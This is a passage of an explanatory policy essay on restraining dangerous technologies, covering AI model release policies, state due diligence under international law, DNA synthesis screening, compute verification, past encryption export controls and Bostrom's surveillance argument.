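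Developers' release policies take effect sooner, since a company can decline to release a model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April because of its hacking ability. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Such a policy binds the company that adopts it, and the company can enforce its terms of use by closing customers' accounts. Some open-weight models come with licences that restrict their use, but these are hard to enforce against an anonymous person with a copy on a private computer.

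A norm against publishing the weights of dangerous models would have to overcome many people's belief that publishing weights is good. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, argues that open models help defenders, and his company used GLM-5.2 to protect itself during a security breach. One critic replies that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week. Chen and Li report that nearly 200 American start-ups have urged Washington not to cut off access to Chinese open models. In Nadelmann's terms, publishing weights is still at the stage where most societies accept the activity and campaigners have only begun to call some of it dangerous.

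A norm against publishing the weights of dangerous models, if one emerged, would have to restrain far fewer actors than a norm for users would. Perhaps a dozen or two companies can train models near the frontier, and governments know who they are. But a single breach would be enough to cause harm, because one company can make its weights available to everyone. The risk of a breach also grows with the number of developers who can each decide to publish, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If ten developers each had an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging a dangerous model and publishing it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 65 per cent.

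## Putting the duty on states and suppliers instead of users

A government can regulate a dozen AI developers far more easily than everyone who might download a model. Other technologies can be regulated in similar ways, because even a person who accepts no rules has to live in some country and often has to buy something from a company. The main constructive reply to sceptics is therefore that a norm does not have to reach every user if it binds the states that shelter them, the firms that supply them, or the people who can repair a weakness before anyone exploits it.

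### What governments owe other countries

In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu, and 44 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible in its 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment. Albania watched the strait so closely that nobody could have mined it without Albania knowing, and it had not warned the ships. The court relied on every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" against the rights of other states.

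This obligation underlies due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps to stop harm to others from its territory. The duty can help even when attackers are anonymous, because the victim has to establish where an attack came from and what the government there knew, but not who carried it out. The court also let victims rely on circumstantial evidence, because they cannot investigate inside another country. But it refused to presume that a government knows about everything that happens on its territory.

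In its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, the International Court of Justice explained that a duty to prevent requires effort rather than success, so harm alone does not prove a breach. A state breaches the duty by manifestly failing to take measures within its power, and a state with more influence over the people responsible has to do more. By this reasoning, a government that learns of a ransomware gang's servers in its capital and does nothing is probably in breach, but not if its police investigate in earnest and lose the trail.

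Governments disagree about whether the duty binds them when the harm comes from a computer. France and the Netherlands think it does. Britain said in 2021 that states had not yet established a specific rule through their practice, and noted that the UN had listed the idea among its voluntary norms.

An unwilling government can ignore the duty with few consequences. Russia has shown that it can find ransomware gangs when it wants to, but the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states accept its jurisdiction. Winning a case may not help much either. In December 1949 the court ordered Albania to pay compensation, but Albania did not pay until the 1990s.

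A government that is too weak to act may not be in breach. In a 2005 case between Congo and Uganda, the court refused to infer that Congo had tolerated rebels in a remote border region because it had not acted against them. This is fair to weak governments, but it lets attackers move to wherever the police are weakest. The victim also has no automatic right to step in. Three weeks after the explosions, British ships swept the Corfu Channel for mines without Albania's consent, and the court ruled that this violated Albanian sovereignty.

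If most states do their duty, criminal gangs have fewer places to work from, and cumulative harm falls. But when a single breach can cause the harm, one refuge may be enough for it to happen. Stronger governments can help weaker ones meet the duty by training and paying for their police, though that does nothing about governments that are unwilling to meet it.

### What a DNA supplier checks

A supplier can act earlier than a court or a police force by refusing to sell what an attack needs. The most developed example is synthetic DNA, which companies make to order from a sequence the customer specifies. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from an American think tank, compared it with more than 200 other points at which someone might interrupt a biological attack, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and judged none as promising. Nearly every way of engineering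 a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and an order shows which sequence the customer wants as well as who the customer is, while an order for pipettes shows only who the customer is.

Screening software compares each ordered sequence with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Suppliers also check the customer. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares recent guidance and finds broad agreement that suppliers should verify every customer's identity. If the order contains a sequence of concern, suppliers should also confirm that the customer is a legitimate researcher with a legitimate use for it.

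Checking sequences is cheap, and free tools exist. Checking customers costs more because somebody has to look up publications, employers and sanctions lists. IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer while matching or exceeding the accuracy of human reviewers.

Screening DNA orders began as a norm among companies. In 2006 somebody bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not vetted the order adequately. Suppliers started screening in the late 2000s, partly out of concern about misuse and partly to protect their reputations and prepare for regulation (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). Leading companies agreed on common procedures through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, so that a customer refused by one member could not simply go to another.

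*Competitive Compliance* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, reports an expert estimate that 20 per cent of orders go unscreened. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have a screening system that outsiders can identify. Both figures can be right if a few large companies fill most orders and some small ones screen without advertising it. The share of suppliers that screen matters more than the share of orders screened, because an attacker can choose a supplier that doesn't screen.

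Even suppliers that screen can miss dangerous orders. In one test described by Zakaria and colleagues, researchers ordered material related to the 1918 influenza virus in the name of an invented organisation that had no laboratory. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped it, including 12 of the 13 consortium members. IFP says that specialists strongly disputed the method, but that several unpublished studies with industry and government also found screening inadequate. These tests measure what an attacker could get, but there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

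### How many suppliers have to screen?

The obvious objection is that a customer refused by one supplier can go to another, so protection may be only as good as the least careful company. Suppliers also have a commercial incentive to be careless. Zakaria and colleagues explain that those with little or no screening can offer lower prices, faster delivery and less paperwork, while responsible competitors pay for safety that benefits everyone.

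IFP replies that screening also deters people from ordering and helps the police find those who do. It compares screening to LoJack, a radio transmitter that American car owners began to hide in their vehicles in the 1980s. Thieves could not tell which cars had one, and thefts fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one. In IFP's own model of DNA orders, screening achieves almost nothing until more than 50 or 60 per cent of suppliers take part, and then the benefits rise quickly. IFP's target is 80 per cent by 2030.

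This reply depends on what happens after a refusal and on whether attackers know which suppliers don't screen. For a rough calculation, suppose 80 per cent of suppliers screen and each of them catches 90 per cent of dangerous orders. An attacker who chooses a supplier at random then fails 72 per cent of the time. If a refusal has no other consequence, the attacker can keep trying and has an 81 per cent chance of succeeding within five attempts (1 − 0.72^5). If every refusal leads to an arrest, the chance of ever succeeding stays at 28 per cent. If the attacker knows which suppliers don't screen, the chance of success is 100 per cent.

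So reporting refused orders and hiding which suppliers don't screen are at least as important as refusing orders. Hiding those suppliers may be difficult, because honest buyers who have to use a certified supplier need to know which ones are certified, and attackers can presumably find out too. Attackers would still have some doubt, because a supplier without a certificate may screen anyway. The comparison with car theft also makes the policy look better than it is. Car thefts do cumulative harm, so a city that halves them has done well, but the attacker in the calculation has to succeed only once.

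### The rules in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that made screening, previously voluntary, a condition of federal research funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its terms. Anyone who receives federal funds for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of a DNA sequence, with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They must also confirm who their customers are, report suspicious orders to the authorities, and keep their records for at least eight years. A single researcher's violation can count against a whole university, which can lose its funding immediately and its eligibility for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October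 2027.

It also covers new benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory. They must not run any job that verified screening software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST must approve. But *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on an article in Science, quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who is worried about the many machines that laboratories already own. The government encourages manufacturers to buy these back but does not require it. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work.

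The policy does not apply to private buyers. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, about three quarters of American buyers of synthetic DNA receive federal funds. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that Americans make 30 to 40 per cent of world purchases. If buyers purchase similar amounts, the policy directly governs about 22 to 30 per cent of the world market.

Its indirect reach may be larger. Suppliers that serve both funded and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, and foreign companies have to comply to sell to American grant holders. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool for this reason. Mehta and Hopkins think that requirements for the whole American market could reduce risk from roughly half of the world's orders. Two bills that would require every supplier to screen are pending in Congress.

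The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025, with fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, and Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. Britain has voluntary guidance. New Zealand's bill has stalled over unrelated provisions on genetically modified organisms. China has no national rule, though some of its largest suppliers belong to the consortium and attest that they screen.

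By IFP's count, 25 per cent of the companies that make gene-length DNA are in the United States, 11 per cent in the European Union and 33 per cent in China. Screening mandates in the United States and the European Union would cover 36 per cent of suppliers, too few to bring much benefit in IFP's model. Adding China would raise that to 69 per cent, just short of the 70 to 80 per cent at which IFP expects a meaningful reduction in risk. Reaching that range would require voluntary screening by suppliers elsewhere.

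### When the bottleneck gets cheaper

In 2002, the materials for a synthetic poliovirus genome cost $300,000. IFP estimates that the equivalent costs less than $1,000 today. Screening can work at the lower price because orders still pass through a supplier. It could fail if buyers no longer need suppliers, or if they can work from material that suppliers have no reason to question.

Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) take this danger seriously in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. They work for Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds DNA screening and helped to develop the strategy that IFP published. They think new laboratory techniques mean that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own, and that AI agents may make many current procedures inadequate without further fixes. They are working on better software and on security for benchtop machines, and they remain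 optimistic. But although they have spent years promoting screening, they accept that they may one day have to give it a lower priority.

Gronvall objects that some ways of altering a pathogen do not require new DNA from a supplier. The best reply is that screening is one barrier among several. Sentinel Bio is now looking at other suppliers an attacker might depend on, such as contract laboratories, automated laboratories and sellers of live pathogens. Each barrier adds another chance of discovering an attacker, as long as the same trick does not defeat them all.

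### What inspectors could learn from AI chips

With AI, the corresponding bottleneck is the computing power needed to train a leading model. As in the nuclear field, inspectors would need to confirm that known facilities, here data centres, are used only as their owners declare, and that nobody has hidden others.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify compliance. The three technical methods are security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. Governments could start using these fairly soon, but would learn little if only a few loyal employees knew about a violation. The technical methods could eventually give much stronger assurance,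 but until engineers solve many remaining problems, a determined government could probably get around them.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 such measures and finds that the ones treaties most need are the least ready. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in data centres that cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. A power meter can show that a data centre is running a heavy workload, but not whether that workload is AI training or a climate simulation.

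Chips that count their own calculations and resist tampering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to come into wide use. Ansari warns that the concentration of chip production in a few companies, which would make it possible to require such chips, may last only about that long.

All six of Baker and colleagues' methods are meant for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. This threshold protects the privacy of smaller users, but it leaves out anyone who runs a downloaded model on a few graphics cards. Developers can also stay below a fixed threshold as their algorithms improve. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want governments to be able to halt dangerous training worldwide. They concede that such improvements would soon make any fixed threshold outdated, and propose that experts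 revise it regularly.

The European Union's AI Act shows how quickly this can happen. It places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 exceeds that threshold but that the open-weight Kimi K2.5, which appeared five months later and scored almost as well, does not.

Inspection of this kind could help two governments trust each other's promises about the next generation of models, but it cannot do much about a model that someone has already published.

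### The encryption controls that failed

The United States once tried to keep software out of foreign hands by restricting its suppliers. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition. Encryption scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Companies needed a licence to export strong encryption, and could generally sell abroad only products with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 a French student used idle machines at several institutions to decrypt a message protected this way in eight days.

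Copying undermined the controls from the start. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal authorities investigated him for three years before dropping the case in 1996. Meanwhile, supporters printed the source code in books, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned a later edition into their computers.

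Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government in 1995, arguing that code was speech. A panel of appeal judges agreed in 1999, but the full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. American companies complained that export controls were losing them sales without achieving anything. A George Washington University survey in 1999 found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. In January 2000 the government let companies export most retail products after a technical review, and let programmers post source code after notifying officials.

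The controls did have some effect. For years, most people outside the United States used browsers with weak encryption because that was what American companies shipped. But anyone with secrets to hide could install PGP, so the rule mostly affected people who used whatever the supplier gave them, and the government had the least reason to worry about them. The controls also left a lasting vulnerability. Many websites still supported the weak export encryption in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could force some connections to use it.

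Other supplier rules may fail in the same way if the product is pure information, foreigners make their own, and most people involved think it should be free. Published AI models come close to meeting all three conditions. DNA is a better candidate for supplier rules because suppliers have to ship a physical product and many of them want the rule. In June 2026, American DNA manufacturers joined the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI in an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Companies that already pay for screening would gain from a law that made their competitors pay too, so they may also have a commercial motive. Chips are physical too, and difficult to make, but Chinese companies are trying hard to replace the American ones. Nadelmann's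 condition that governments must be able to enforce a ban applies to suppliers as well as smugglers.

### A head start for defenders

If a capability will eventually spread, its developer can at least give defenders a chance to use it before attackers do. In April 2026, under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations its model Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

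The length of the advantage and the speed at which defenders can use it both matter. Suppose they repair half of the remaining vulnerable machines each month. After two months a quarter are still open to attack, and after six months about one in 64. Even two months prevents a great deal of damage from ransomware and other cumulative harms. But an attacker who needs only one particular power station can wait and see whether it is among the quarter still vulnerable.

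The advantage in this case is hard to measure. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that it was unclear how much the model helped in practice with finding them. Defenders need to find flaws before they can fix them. Once a fix is published, attackers can use AI models to turn it into an attack on people who have not installed it. A head start may therefore do little for a hospital that updates its computers once a year. No company can decide alone how long defenders have, because rivals may release similar models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in April, as Mythos Preview did, and made a similar jump in hacking ability.

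Biological defences would take much longer. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, but IFP points out that low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate supplies of COVID-19 vaccine, during the fastest rollout in history. IFP therefore treats DNA screening as a way to gain time for vaccines, treatments and protective equipment. Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals. Unlike rules, these defences work against natural epidemics and unidentified attackers.

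### Watching everyone

Supplier rules are hardest to apply to a technology that needs no supplier. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis addresses what might follow from such a technology. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or a shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives.

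Changing everyone's motives looks hopeless if one exception is enough to cause catastrophe, so Bostrom considers far stronger policing and global governance. His most extreme example is a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officials when someone seems to be preparing a forbidden act. Bostrom does not recommend building this now and acknowledges that it could support tyranny, but he argues that it might be the only way to survive if a new technology made mass destruction easy enough.

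Critics can accept the condition and still oppose surveillance as the remedy. Nobody knows whether the urn contains a black ball of this sort, while the loss of privacy would be certain and immediate. The economist Bryan Caplan had already argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a worldwide totalitarian government would be a catastrophe in its own right, and might last much longer than earlier dictatorships because it would have no foreign rivals. Even a small yearly chance that someone will seize a surveillance system and abuse it beyond recovery also adds up over a century.

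Checks on suppliers partly address this worry. A DNA company learns what its customers order but not what they say in private, and an inspector who counts chips in large data centres has no reason to look at anyone's laptop. Baker and colleagues recommend further protections, such as methods that confirm a claim without revealing a developer's models and a rule that several parties must approve any enforcement. They warn that verification without such protections could expose secrets and concentrate power.

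This approach works only while there is a bottleneck to monitor. The American policy already extends from suppliers to laboratories, by requiring new benchtop machines to include an authorisation step. As the equipment becomes smaller and cheaper, inspectors have to check more places, and more private ones. Governments then face the choice that supplier rules were supposed to avoid. They can accept more risk, watch more people, or invest in defences that work whoever the attacker is. The case for such defences grows as the other two options get worse.

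### Rules made by a few for everyone

A supplier can enforce a rule that its customers never accepted. This makes the method attractive, but critics can object that a few rich countries and companies are governing everyone else. Mehta and Hopkins favour using access to the American market to spread screening, as a substitute for slow diplomacy. They also warn of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

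The complaint is partly about fairness and partly about whether the system will work. In Hurd's terms, a foreign supplier that screens only to keep its American customers is acting from self-interest. It will stop screening if those customers leave, and a supplier with no American customers may never start. Countries that see a rule as a tool of American power also have a reason to build their own supply, as China is trying to do with chips.

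For DNA, the lack of rules and screening seems to be a bigger problem than outright opposition. Interviews in 15 African countries found that researchers' suppliers did little or no screening, largely because few African governments have clear rules. Zakaria and colleagues add that such gaps often also reflect cost and the absence of any national policy. They fear that rich countries will make matters worse by requiring the most advanced methods as a condition of taking part, and propose that suppliers start with basic sequence and identity checks and improve over time.

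Some of the rules already come from a broader group of countries. The International Organization for Standardization published a globally negotiated standard for DNA screening in 2024, though no country has to adopt it. Experts from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America helped develop the Common Mechanism, a free screening tool, and its backers based it in Switzerland so that it would not seem to belong to any one government.

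Anthropic chose which organisations would receive Mythos Preview, and a hospital or government that it left out had no vote and no appeal. A defender of the company can reply that releasing the model to everybody would also have been one company's decision, with consequences for people who had no say in it. That is true, but it justifies delaying general release better than it justifies the choice of recipients. A public body could set the criteria for early access and include the organisations that protect the most people instead of those with the best connections.

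Fair treatment matters for customers too. A biologist at a small, little-known laboratory without an institutional email address may look suspicious to a supplier on another continent. If responsible companies turn such customers away without giving them a chance to explain, those customers will buy from companies that ask no questions, which helps keep those companies in business.
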